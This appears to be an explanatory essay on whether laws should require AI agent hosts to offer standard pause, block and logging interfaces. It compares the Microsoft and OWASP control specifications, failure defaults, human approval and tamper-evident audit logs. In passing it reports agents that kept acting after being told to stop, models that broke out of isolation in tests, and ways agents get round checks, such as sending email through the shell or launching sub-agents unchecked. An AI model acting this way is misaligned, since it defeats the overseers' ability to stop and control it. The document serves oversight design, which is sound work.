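# Should agent hosts be required to expose standard oversight and interruption interfaces?

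## What an agent host is, and what the proposed requirement says

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, running commands, sending messages or moving money. This software is the agent host. It runs the agent's loop, passes the model's requests to outside tools and returns the results. Engineers also call it a harness, a runtime or an agent framework. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. An agent's actions usually pass through its host, so the host is a natural place to supervise the agent. The proposed law would require hosts to offer the same means of pausing an agent, blocking an action and recording what the agent did, so that one outside tool could oversee agents from many vendors.

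### The agent loop

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It carries nothing over from one call to the next, and it cannot open a file or reach a bank account. The host provides both continuity and the ability to act. It sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, the host carries out the action, adds the result to the session's history and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. GitHub's and Anthropic's developer documentation both describe this process, as does Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, a page about a third framework. GitHub describes its own host as "purely mechanical", meaning that the model's output determines whether the loop continues. Hosts usually also limit the number of iterations. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent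 Harness*, a United Nations University report, found such a limit in every host reviewed.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customer emails and issues refunds. A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived broken. The host sends the model the email, the shop's instructions and a list of three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The host queries the shop's database and tells the model that the order was paid for and delivered on Tuesday. The model then requests a $64 refund. The host passes the request to the payment company, using credentials that the shop supplied, and the money leaves the shop's account. This is a side effect, a change that a tool call makes in the outside world. The host returns the confirmation to the model, which then requests an email to the customer. After the host sends the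 email, the model writes a closing note with no tool call. The task took four calls to the model and three tool calls, of which only the refund and the email had side effects.

| Party | What it controls in the refund task | What lies beyond its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which tool to request, with what amount, and when to make no further request | Execution of the request |
| Host | The text the model receives; whether and when a tool call runs; the session's history | What a tool does once it has the request |
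| Tool (here the payment company's service) | Acceptance of the refund, its own limits, the moment the money moves | The chain of steps that led to the request |
| Deploying organisation (the shop) | The choice of model and host, the instructions, the credentials, the list of actions that need staff approval | The design of the host, unless the shop wrote it |

The literature draws these boundaries less cleanly than the table does. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) note in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that "harness" has no settled definition. They define it as the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment, which excludes the model's weights and whatever the agent works on, such as a company's codebase. Liu draws nearly the same line, but also treats the platform, the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent, as separate.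 Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) instead defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, and counts the product in which the agent runs as part of the "environment". A statute that placed a duty on "the harness" could therefore bind different code depending on which definition the drafters used. Defining the host as the software that executes tool calls avoids most of this problem.

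### Why the host is a candidate for regulation

When a model requests a refund, the host is the software that can still refuse the request before it reaches the payment company. Liu divides the host into eight layers, one of which addresses the question "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?" The host can refuse without the model's cooperation, even if the model ignores a typed instruction. Liu describes agents that acknowledged "stop" in words and went on acting.

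Evidence also suggests that the host changes what a given model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% under one host and 12% under another. They also relay a preliminary safety result from OpenAI, whose models broke out of isolation during internal tests in July 2026 and compromised outside systems. In an evaluation that OpenAI developed afterwards, the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under a production host and system prompt, compared with the research set-up. The figure comes from a single evaluation, and the system prompt changed along with the host, so the drop cannot be attributed to the host alone.

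Anthropic observes that policy discussion centres on the model, although a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefits of good model training. Liu concludes that regulators should not automatically treat approval of a model as approval of any host built around it.

People can also intervene outside the host. The shop can revoke the agent's credentials, and the payment company can decline the refund. But the payment company sees only refund requests, whereas the host also handles the database query and the email. Stopping the agent does not reverse a refund that has already gone through.

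### Stopping one agent and shutting down a model

Public debate about "kill switches" is often about model-level shutdown instead, in which the provider stops running a model or cuts off access to it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, with the last on 1 July.

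If the shop's agent had run on Fable 5, the withdrawal would have cut it off along with every other agent and conversation on that model, whether or not anything was wrong with them. This might have happened after the refund and before the email. The agent might also have kept running, since Liu lists fallback routing among the ordinary functions of a host. With fallback routing, a host switches to another model when the first is unavailable.

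A stop at the host works on one agent, whichever model it uses, and can preserve the session so that staff can see how far the work had gone. But the same model keeps running under other hosts, and any task the agent has already handed to another agent may keep running too. Perez regards this as the characteristic difficulty of agents, because many actors share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop the system at each point where someone could do so. A duty on hosts would be one part of such a scheme and would not replace the duties at other points.

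### The requirement

The proposal would require every covered host to accept pause, block and log commands in a common form from an authorised overseer.

Pausing an agent means halting it between steps and keeping its state so that the work can resume. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for supervising agents in use, explicitly requires the host to save the state of execution at the point of interruption and let the agent restart from it. In Liu's practical test, an operator interrupts an agent partway through its work. The host should still have a record of which steps are complete, should not repeat a destructive step, and should wait for fresh permission before continuing.

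Blocking is narrower because the host refuses one action and lets the rest of the work continue. The shop could block refunds above $200, for example, while the agent kept answering emails. To support this, the host must consult an outside check at a fixed point before it runs the tool call. Logging means the host records what the model requested, what the host executed and what came back, and hands over that record on command.

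"In a common form" means through a common interface, which is one published set of commands, data formats and behaviours that every vendor supports. Behaviour matters as much as format. In the five-plane design, a pause may have a time limit, after which the agent resumes. Another vendor could reasonably keep the agent paused until a person releases it. If an overseer sent the same pause command to both hosts, the first agent could resume and issue a refund that nobody wanted, while the second stayed paused.

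An overseer is the person, organisation or program entitled to give the commands. In the example, it could be the shop's fraud team, a monitoring company that the shop hires or, under some versions of the idea, a public authority. The word "covered" allows for exemptions. Liu would scale the burden to the risk, so it would be lighter for an agent that only reads an internal knowledge base than for one that can write to databases or send messages.

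Even a complete interface would address only part of what stopping an agent involves. Perez argues that a means of interruption is an institutional practice and cannot be reduced to a device. That practice involves four questions: what it is technically possible to interrupt, who has authority to do so, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. A host requirement settles what can be interrupted and forces someone to decide who has authority. It does not address evidence or expertise, so the shop could install a fully compliant host and have nobody on duty who knows when to interrupt an agent.

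### Calls for standardised interruption

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the most direct call. It asks for "standardised mechanisms enabling trusted and authorised overseers to safely stop" individual actions as well as an agent's whole run. It suggests that automated oversight systems may need some of the same permissions because they can react faster than people. It also asks for a way to track work that an agent has delegated to other agents, and a procedure for resuming safely if a stop turns out to be unwarranted. These proposals take up one paragraph of a larger design for sandboxed markets in which agents deal with one another, and interruptibility is a condition of entry to those markets. The paragraph doesn't specify any commands or propose a statute for hosts in general.

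Participants in the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organised in May 2026, made interruptibility one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They define this as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. They want developers to build these controls outside the agent's own reasoning loop. The participants call for this ability but set out no common stop command, although they regard shared protocols for agents as a common interest of rival companies and countries.

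Nearby proposals ask for less. Gertler and colleagues would standardise how vendors describe a host, and expressly leave its design alone.

### The argument in six premises

None of these texts makes the full case for a legal duty on hosts. That case needs six premises.

1. Hosts can perform the three functions reliably, on real agents in the middle of real tasks.
2. A common form adds something that a functional duty does not. A functional duty requires a capability, such as being able to stop, and leaves the design to the vendor.
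3. Tests can tell a compliant host from a non-compliant one.
4. Vendors will not supply the interface well enough unasked.
5. The interface's own dangers are smaller than its benefits. A command that lets the fraud team freeze the shop's agent would do the same for anyone who stole the team's credentials.
6. Enough of the agents that matter run on hosts the law can reach.

A mandate needs all six, but the consequences differ depending on which one fails. If standardizing the interface adds nothing, lawmakers can still require every host to be stoppable and let each vendor choose the method. If vendors would converge on a shared interface anyway, a voluntary standard is enough without a statute. If the dangers of a shared interface outweigh its benefits, even a voluntary standard is a mistake. Reach is a matter of degree, so a duty that covered only half of the consequential agents might still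 be worth having, provided that the risky deployments did not move to hosts outside the law.

Anthropic argues that open protocols let designers build security properties into shared infrastructure once, instead of patching each deployment separately. This argument favours a common form for oversight interfaces, but Anthropic had in mind the Model Context Protocol, its open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Whether the argument also applies to oversight commands is an open question.

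Perez used two language models to code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, which offers evidence on whether vendors provide enough means of stopping a system without being required to. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that the analysis retained, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while in cases of informational and economic harm the legal authority was mostly missing. The 80% is a poor guide to how hosts perform in general, because a database of incidents leaves out occasions when a stop worked and nothing newsworthy followed. The contrast between agents and other systems is more useful. It supports some duty to build the technical capacity, but it doesn't support choosing a common interface over a functional duty.

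The other premises matter only if the first one holds. If hosts cannot reliably carry out a command, putting that command in a common form would give overseers false assurance about every vendor's host.

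## Blocking an action before it happens

Two open designs that appeared within a week of each other in 2026, one begun at the security company Zenity and one at Microsoft, specify in detail how to block an agent's actions. In both, the host pauses at fixed moments and consults a check outside the model. This protects people only if every harmful action passes through the check and the host has a rule for what to do when the check doesn't respond. The two designs set opposite defaults for that rule.

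### How a host intercepts an action

Engineers call the fixed moment at which a host consults its check an interception point, or hook. In the shop's refund task, the important one falls between the model's request for a $64 refund and the host's message to the payment company. Four things happen there:

1. The host holds the tool call instead of running it.
2. The host sends the check a structured description of the call, with the tool's name, the amount, the order number and usually some history of the session.
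3. The check returns a verdict. The check may be a set of written rules, a classifier, a second language model or a person.
4. The host enforces the verdict. It runs the call, refuses it, runs an altered version or waits for a person.

Unlike ordinary access control, a check that receives the session's earlier tool calls can refuse an action because of what the agent has already done. The shop's payment credential is as valid for a fifth refund on the same kettle as for the first, but the check can refuse the fifth. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack credential that is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. As Microsoft also explains, a written instruction to the model is a poor substitute for such a check because the instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as the customers' emails, including any that an attacker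 wrote.

A model that is denied an action usually tries something else. Strands Agents' *Interventions*, the documentation for one host's blocking system, describes the model receiving the reason for a denial and adjusting its approach. A check can also return "guide", which cancels the call and gives the model feedback for another attempt. The host doesn't limit these retries, so whoever writes the check has to set a limit. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) argues that unexplained denials cause loops in which an agent repeats a request that will fail again, and proposes that each denial list the actions still available. A compromised agent could use the same list to look for a way around the rule.

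A check that runs after the tool can keep the result from the model, but it can't undo an action the tool has already taken, such as issuing a refund. If a denial arrives after the tool has run, Strands Agents' host ignores it and issues a warning.

Small tests show that real hosts can block actions on request, at least in simple cases. In *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*, bar-capsule (2026) connected Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and NVIDIA's agent toolkit to the OWASP Agent Control Standard, the design begun at Zenity, without changing the agent's own code. In live tests, Claude Code ran a harmless command and blocked a destructive one. On NVIDIA's toolkit, a counter that the blocked function would have increased stayed at zero. The tests cover few calls, and the contributor who built the connections also wrote the tests.

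### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every side effect passes through the check. A host can intercept every tool call and still not achieve this.

Suppose the shop blocks its agent's email tool after a run of misaddressed messages, but leaves the agent a command line for searching log files. The agent could still send email with a shell command, because the host would treat it as a call to the shell tool and not apply the email rule. The shop could add a rule for shell commands, but many different commands can send email. The sample check that bar-capsule supplied used pattern matching to find destructive commands, and a reviewer, Rock Lambros, found several equivalent commands that it missed. The contributor then added more patterns, which catches more commands but still not all of them. Blocking the shell's network access would stop the email however the command was written.

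Lambros found other gaps where the host provided no way to block an action. Claude Code's hook for the start of a sub-agent could not stop it from starting, and the sample check let the agent launch sub-agents by default, so a sub-agent could start work before any check on whether it should be launched. The contributor then placed a check on the tool that launches sub-agents. In Cursor, a file read went ahead even after the check had denied it. An overseer's tool can use only the interception points that the vendor has built, which is an argument for requiring certain points by law.

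Where the check runs also matters, because a check inside the agent's own software shares that software's weaknesses. agentgateway (2026), which makes a gateway between agents and tools, describes the inside of the agent as untrusted and recommends checking at the gateway. But a gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, and a command that deletes local files never does. Sato's proposal defines three levels of conformance based on where the enforcing component runs. At the lowest level, it is a library within the application. At the middle level, it is a separate process whose signing key the agent's code cannot reach. At the highest level, it runs in hardware that can prove what software it is running.

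BIAN, the Banking Industry Architecture Network, adds another check at the service that receives the agent's instruction. Before carrying out the instruction, the service sends the action's identifier to a control server. The server checks that the agent's permission is still valid and covers this tool, and that the policy verdict allows the action. If the payment company did this, it would refuse an unapproved refund even from a compromised host, but the check protects only the services that install it.

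Hosts therefore could not always comply with a statute that required complete mediation from them alone. They could meet a narrower duty to check every tool call they execute, including calls that start other agents, and to confine any tool whose effects they cannot inspect.

### When the check does not respond

When the check is missing, broken or late, a host either refuses the action (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open).

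Suppose the shop's fraud check goes offline and a refund request times out. A fail-open host sends the money unchecked, while a fail-closed host holds it and honest customers wait. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a record of a design decision, argues for failing closed because an attacker who can cause errors, for instance by sending malformed data or exhausting the server, could otherwise switch off every rule. Microsoft's policy engine denies the action on any evaluation error, including a time-out in an outside service, and has no setting that reverses this. Microsoft accepts that a faulty rule will block legitimate work until somebody repairs it, but argues that such failures are visible, whereas a fail-open error may go unnoticed.

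The OWASP Agent Control Standard has the opposite default. According to the notes with bar-capsule's code, a host that receives no decision proceeds and records that it did so, unless the deployment has chosen refusal. In Strands Agents, an error in a check stops the whole run by default, but developers can set each check to deny only that action or carry on. Strands Agents recommends denial for security checks and carrying on for tasks such as logging, where availability matters more.

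Failing closed, which means blocking an action when its review fails, disrupts ordinary work. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex that screens actions before a person sees them. Sometimes the reviewer finishes without returning a decision, for example because the session has grown too long for it to read. Codex then denies the action, rates it high-risk and stalls until someone intervenes. These stalls often give staff a reason to turn the reviewer off.

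Refusing an action may also leave things worse than completing it would. If the agent has already recorded the kettle as returned when the check fails, refusing the refund leaves the customer without the kettle or the money. Whether refusal is safer depends on the action and on how far the task has gone, so a single rule for every tool call would sometimes be wrong.

Failing closed covers only breakdowns that the host recognises. Two of bar-capsule's three adapters originally let an action proceed if the check returned a verdict they did not recognise, such as a misspelt "deny". The contributor corrected this after Lambros's review. Failing closed also does not make up for a missing rule. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a runtime that denies on every error, but its sample policy allows any action not covered by a listed exception. An action that should have been listed but was not would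 therefore go ahead without triggering an error.

### The Microsoft Agent Control Specification

*Introducing Agent Control Specification* (Crumm, 2026) presented Microsoft's design on 2 June. The Microsoft Agent Control Specification consists of a format for policy files and software that evaluates them. The software returns a verdict, and the host is responsible for carrying it out.

The specification defines eight interception points:

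- when the agent starts
- when the user's input arrives
- before each call to the model
- after each call to the model
- before each tool call
- after each tool call
- before the final output leaves the agent
- when the agent shuts down

At each interception point, the host submits a snapshot of what is happening, and the software puts it into a standard policy input. This input also identifies the interception point and the item under review, such as the arguments of a tool call. It includes the tool's security labels and any evidence from classifiers or outside services.

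The software keeps no memory between calls, so the same policy, snapshot and outside evidence always produce the same verdict. This lets an auditor rerun a disputed decision. But the verdict is reliable only if the snapshot is accurate and complete. If the host leaves out that the agent has opened a confidential file, a rule about confidential files won't be triggered.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* now defines five verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, and "warn" does the same but records a warning. "Deny" blocks the action. "Escalate" sends it to an approval system, and the host must refuse the action if it has no such system. "Transform" replaces the item under review with an altered one, such as an email with a passage removed. When the specification launched in June, it had four verdicts and treated redaction as a separate effect, so an implementation written from the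 launch article no longer matches it.

Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. One policy file sets a rule that runs before each tool call and denies emails to external addresses. A host written in Python and another written in Node, a JavaScript environment, load the same file and submit the same proposed email to an outside address, and both receive "deny". In the tutorial's extended example, an ordinary email is sent unchanged, one that contains a tracking code is sent with the code removed, and one to a blocked domain is not sent. When the reader then deliberately changes the policy file to point to a tool name that doesn't exist, the software denies the call.

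This demonstrates less portability than it first appears to, because the Python and Node versions are thin layers over the same compiled engine and could hardly disagree. For an overseer with agents from several vendors, the harder problem is getting independent hosts to describe the same situation with the same snapshot. The example doesn't test this because it supplies the snapshot.

The design is not final. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* gives the version as 0.3.1-beta. Microsoft has merged the specification into that toolkit, its larger package for supervising agents, and lists five differences between the toolkit's version and the original. It has released the toolkit's version as a public preview, and details may change.

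### The OWASP Agent Control Standard

The OWASP Agent Control Standard became public at version 0.1.0 on 27 May 2026, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026). Fogel works at Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors. On 2 September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), a large open community that publishes guidance on AI security, announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

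The standard specifies the messages that the host exchanges with a separate program called a Guardian Agent, which returns the verdicts. The Agent Control Standard launch announcement divides the work into three layers. Instrument defines the hooks and the exchange with the Guardian. Trace sets out how to record events in formats that security teams already use. Inspect produces a live inventory of the agent's models, tools, data sources and memory stores. A Guardian can refuse a whole session if the inventory contains a banned component. Hosts that implement only the basic form of Inspect send the inventory once, so a model that the host swaps in mid-session would not appear in it.

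The v0.1.0 text of the OWASP Agent Control Standard defines sixteen checkpoints. Six are compulsory:

- the start of the session
- the incoming message or trigger
- the request for a tool call
- the result of a tool call
- the agent's response
- the end of the session

The other checkpoints cover events such as writing to memory, retrieving documents and starting a sub-agent. A host should support these checkpoints if it can observe the events. Since the sub-agent checkpoint is optional, a host can conform to the standard and still have the delegation gap that Lambros found.

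A session opens with a handshake in which the host and Guardian agree on a version and the optional parts both support. Each later message has a unique identifier and a timestamp, and the Guardian must reject repeats so that an attacker can't capture an approved request and reuse it.

The launch announcement mentions the verdicts "allow", "deny" and "modify". The v0.1.0 text also requires "ask", which refers the action to a person, and "defer", which postpones the decision. As first published, the text let a Guardian defer until it had more context but defined no message for supplying that context, so two compliant products could treat the same deferred refund differently.

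Other parts of the compulsory core have also changed. A June proposal would make "modify" recommended rather than required. The pre-release text made message signing optional, but the version Lambros cited in June required a basic signature.

Lambros's review also found that none of the three adapters sent messages in the form the standard prescribes. A Guardian that enforced the published format would have rejected all their messages, but the tests had passed because the sample Guardian contained the same mistake. If two vendors had made different mistakes, their products would each have worked alone but not with each other. The contributor fixed the messages and added tests against the published format.

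| | Microsoft Agent Control Specification | OWASP Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Points covered | Eight, from start-up to shutdown | Sixteen, six of them compulsory; the rest include memory and sub-agents |
| Verdicts | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer |
| Message format | A policy file and a JSON snapshot, which a software library evaluates | JSON-RPC messages between the host and a separate Guardian |
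| Behaviour on failure | Deny | Proceed and record it, unless the deployment chooses denial |
| Conformance fixtures | Sample snapshots with expected verdicts, run across Microsoft's own language kits | Written profiles; contributed tests against the message format; a conformance programme still an open issue in June 2026 |
| Governance | Microsoft controls the source; MIT licence | OWASP GenAI Security Project; MIT licence |

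The designs could work together if someone wrote a translation between them. A Guardian could then receive a message in the OWASP format and evaluate it with a Microsoft policy file. But the designs would still differ on what happens when a check can't run. If a shared fraud check went offline, one shop's host would refuse a refund and another's would send it, even though both shops used the same policy.

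### Approval by a person

A verdict that refers an action to a person requires a way to send the request and return the reply. AG-UI's draft *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal* would add this to the AG-UI protocol, which connects agents to user interfaces. Under the proposal, the agent's run ends with the outcome "interrupt", an identifier, a reason and the details of the proposed action. The person's reply starts a new run in the same thread and includes the identifier. The person can also change the action in the reply, for example by approving a mass deletion only in batches of ten.

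The proposal standardises the exchange with the person but leaves enforcement to the host. The agent's side raises the interrupt, so the protocol offers no protection if that never happens. Agents should also handle a missing or invalid reply "gracefully", but they aren't explicitly required to refuse.

A person who receives many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tends to start approving them without reading. This approval fatigue also occurs with hospital alarms and browser security warnings. Suppose the shop's agent issues 300 refunds a day and one in 3,000 is wrong. A member of staff who approves each refund would see a bad one about every ten days. Careful reading would almost never catch an error, and each pause would delay a customer. The analogies and arithmetic give reason to expect fatigue, but they don't measure how often people approve dangerous agent actions.

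Designers reduce the number of approval requests in different ways. BIAN's *Introduction* describes a protocol in which low- and medium-risk actions go through without a pause and high-risk ones wait for a signature. Codex has its automatic reviewer check requests first. Docker's *Hooks* lets a script approve or deny tool calls without prompting the user.

Each method depends on a judgement made elsewhere. In BIAN's sample code, the agent's own program declares the risk level of its task, so a payment it labels "medium" could go through without the signature unless the server applies a stricter rule. An automatic reviewer can be wrong, and it may read the same hostile text that misled the agent.

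Approval fatigue also matters for how a law is worded. If a statute counted every human approval as oversight, a vendor could comply by prompting constantly. A rule that reserved approvals for irreversible or costly actions would give staff fewer requests and more reason to read them. An overseer could look for fatigue if hosts recorded how long each approval took and what share of requests people refused.

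### Other efforts and their standing

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, at version 0.9, is an industry body's open specification, written with banks in mind but applicable to any agent. No bank has to use it. Before an action can run, the agent's program registers the task, names an accountable owner and obtains a permission limited to particular actions. The server then evaluates the policy and returns one of four verdicts: allow, require approval, deny or quarantine, which holds the task for review. If any step is missing, the action does not run. BIAN reports a conformance suite of more than 200 tests, which is more than either of the larger designs offers for independent vendors.

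The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has received many proposals. Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, which expires within six months and, under its standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress. The "Standards Track" label on Sato's draft is the status its author hopes it will get. The 10 June version expires on 10 December 2026. Under the draft, an agent would declare its goal, reasoning and confidence before every action, and a person would be alerted if the action then differed from the declaration.

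The other drafts focus on proof. Schrock (2026), in *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts*, would tie every decision to the exact action under review and to a receipt that others can verify offline. *CCS Runtime Verification Receipt* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of the request, the configuration and the rules behind each verdict. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026) addresses the difference between receiving a command and applying it. A host may receive an overseer's command but never apply it, and a log that records only "delivered" would not show the failure. If the command concerns several agents, proof that one received it does not show that the others did.

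Patents are another complication. *AGTP* (2026), another Internet-Draft, says that its author may have patent applications pending on some of its extensions, though the core is intended to be royalty-free. A regulator would need to settle such claims before making any draft compulsory.

Two larger institutions do related work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. NIST standards are generally voluntary, so its endorsement would be influential but not binding. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced in December 2025, oversees the Model Context Protocol. That protocol already carries requests between hosts and tools, so it could also carry verdicts. The roadmap of the OWASP Agent Control Standard does not add "deny" and "modify"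 to the protocol until version 3.

### Is there a common core?

The vocabularies agree more than their number suggests:

| Specification | Let it run | Refuse | Refer it for approval | Change it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | allow, warn | deny | escalate | transform | |
| OWASP | allow | deny | ask | modify | defer |
| Strands Agents | proceed | deny | confirm | transform | guide |
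| BIAN | allow | deny | require approval | | quarantine |
| Schrock | allow | deny | allow with sign-off | | observe |
| *CCS Runtime Verification Receipt* | allow | deny | escalate | | |

All six can allow an action, deny it or escalate it. Three can also change an action, though the OWASP project has considered making that optional. Allow, deny and escalate would therefore make a defensible minimum, which a regulator could require without favoring any one of the six.

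The common fields are nearly as easy to find. A request to the check would need:

- a unique identifier and a time stamp
- the identity of the agent and the session
- the name of the interception point
- the tool and its exact arguments
- the relevant history of the session

The reply would need:

- the identifier of the request
- the verdict and a reason code
- a link to the exact arguments that the check examined, so that a host could not obtain approval for a $64 refund and send $640
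- a time limit, with the action the host must take when it runs out

Not every specification includes all of these. For example, the OWASP standard requires requests to have an identifier and a timestamp, but Microsoft's basic policy input shows neither.

The history is the hardest field to standardise because each check needs different parts of it. A check on refunds needs earlier payments, while a check on email needs the list of files the agent has read. If the law didn't specify the contents, vendors could comply while sending very little, but requiring the full history would give each check private customer data it didn't need. A required minimum, such as the session's earlier tool calls and their verdicts, would support many rules without copying every document to the overseer.

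Neither of the two main specifications is ready to be written whole into a statute. Both are early versions whose verdicts were partly changed or reconsidered within months of publication. A regulator could adopt the three verdicts and the short list of fields now, but it would have to write its own rule for what happens when the check fails, because the leading designs contradict each other. That rule would probably have to vary with the action. A host that lost contact with its check might still look up an order, but it would hold a new payment until it regained contact or a person with authority decided.

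## Recording what an agent did

When a check approves an action that turns out to be wrong, staff have to work out what happened, mostly from the host's records. The word "log" can refer to three different kinds of record. A law that required "logging" without specifying which kind would let vendors supply whichever was cheapest.

### Traces, audit logs and incident recorders

A debugging trace records each step a program takes to handle a request, so engineers can see where the request failed or slowed down. Keeping every step of every request is expensive, so many systems store only a sample and delete it after days or weeks.

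An audit log is for readers who have reason not to rely on the vendor's account, such as an auditor, a regulator or a customer disputing a charge. It can be much less detailed than a trace, but it must record every action of the kinds it covers. If the shop logged only one refund in ten, it would probably have no entry for a disputed refund.

An incident recorder captures far more detail, including the text the model received, but keeps it only briefly. It overwrites old records with new ones until something goes wrong, and then someone saves the records that remain.

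| | Debugging trace | Audit log | Incident recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Engineers at the vendor and the shop | Auditors, regulators, parties to a dispute | Investigators, after an incident |
| Usual retention | Days or weeks | Months or years, often under a law or contract | A short rolling period, frozen after an incident |
| What counts as tampering | Very little, since sampling, editing and early deletion are routine | Any hidden change, deletion or gap, including an administrator's | Switching the recorder off, or altering or overwriting its contents after an incident |

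Engineers can reasonably delete old traces to save storage, but if a vendor keeps traces and the audit log in one store, that cleanup can also destroy audit evidence. One stream of events can still feed all three records if the host writes the audit copy before it samples or trims anything.

### What a useful entry contains

Each entry in an audit log needs enough information for a stranger to understand the action:

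- the agent and the host, with their versions
- the person who set the task, or the task's identifier if no person did
- the tool and its exact arguments
- the check's verdict, and which rule or person gave it
- the time
- the result
- a link to the parent entry, if another agent handed over the work

The result needs its own field because a host may request a payment that the payment company then declines. Recorded times can also be inconsistent, because the clocks on two hosts can differ by several seconds. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging in AI systems, tells vendors to explain and justify the accuracy of their timestamps. It also says the order of entries should match the order of events where technically feasible.

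The log should also record the overseer's commands. If the fraud team pauses an agent and a customer's refund arrives late, the log should show who paused the agent. The ISO/IEC draft lists human oversight among the triggers for logging and gives a user override as an example event type.

Some formats also store the model's stated reason for an action. In an example from OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a guide to logging agents' actions for security teams, an agent queries a database and gives the reason "User requested customer information". The stated reason can help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't replace a record of who set the task, because a model can be wrong about its own behaviour.

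### Rebuilding a wrong payment

Suppose the shop's support agent runs on host A and passes refunds to a payments agent on host B, which another company supplies. The support agent handles two customers at about the same time. One should get $64 for a broken kettle, on a card ending in 1881. The other should get $640 for a returned sofa, on a card ending in 4407. The payments agent makes only one payment, $640 to card 1881, and then crashes.

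| Entry | Time | Agent and host | Task | Tool and arguments | Verdict | Result | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10:02:11 | Support agent, host A | Kettle complaint | Hand over refund: $64, card 1881 | Allow | Accepted | None |
| A2 | 10:02:12 | Support agent, host A | Sofa return | Hand over refund: $640, card 4407 | Allow | Accepted | None |
| B1 | 10:02:14 | Payments agent, host B | Shop's refund account | Pay $640 to card 1881 | Allow | Paid | A1 |

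An investigator starts from the payment, finds entry B1 and follows its parent link to A1, which shows that the support agent asked for $64. The payment went to the right customer, but the amount was wrong because of an error on host B. The verdict shows that host B's check approved $640. Giving that check the amount in the original request would let it refuse a payment that doesn't match.

Without the parent link, the investigator cannot tell what went wrong. The card number in B1 matches the kettle request, but the amount matches the sofa request. Host B may have changed the amount of the kettle refund or sent the sofa refund to the wrong card, and these faults need different repairs. The times don't show which fault occurred because both requests arrived within three seconds of the payment. Host B's task field doesn't help either, since the only information host B has is that the shop's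 account is paying.

Investigators can often recover other missing fields from elsewhere, such as the payment company's own record of the amount, the card and the time. But the parent link exists only if host A sends an identifier with the request and host B stores it. A functional duty to keep complete logs would not guarantee this, because each vendor could log everything its own host did without connecting its records to the other's. This is an argument for a common form, but only for one shared identifier and a rule for passing it on, which is much less than a complete common interface.

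One of OWASP's samples shows how such a link can work. A planning agent delegates a task to an executing agent, and the record carries a trace identifier that later entries can repeat. But none of the samples includes the name of the person behind the task, and the user field contains the agent's own name. The samples also omit the result of any check, so an investigator could see that a tool ran but not whether anything had approved it.

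### Detecting alteration

An overseer who receives a complete log still has to know that nobody has edited it. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct different data that produces a chosen hash.

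Here is a chain for the wrong payment, with invented four-character hashes in place of the usual 64 characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check allows $640 to card 1881 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Host sends $640 to card 1881 | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Payment company confirms | b204 | 59af |

Suppose an employee of host B's vendor changes $640 to $64 in entry 2. The altered entry produces the hash 13d8, but entry 3 still contains b204. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch and know that something before entry 3 has changed.

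A careful forger would also replace b204 with 13d8 in entry 3. That changes entry 3's hash from 59af to, say, e660, but no later entry refers to it, so the chain looks sound again. The safeguard therefore works only if someone outside the vendor has a copy of the latest hash. If host B had sent 59af to the overseer on the day of the payment, the forged log's final hash would not match the overseer's copy. The more often the host sends its latest hash, the less time a forger has to rewrite recent entries without detection.

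A hash chain also can't reveal an action that the host never logged or an entry that was false when the host wrote it. If host B had paid the $640 without writing an entry, the chain would still be consistent. To find such errors, the shop needs a second source to compare with the log, such as the payment company's statement. For a command that deletes a local file, there may be no second source.

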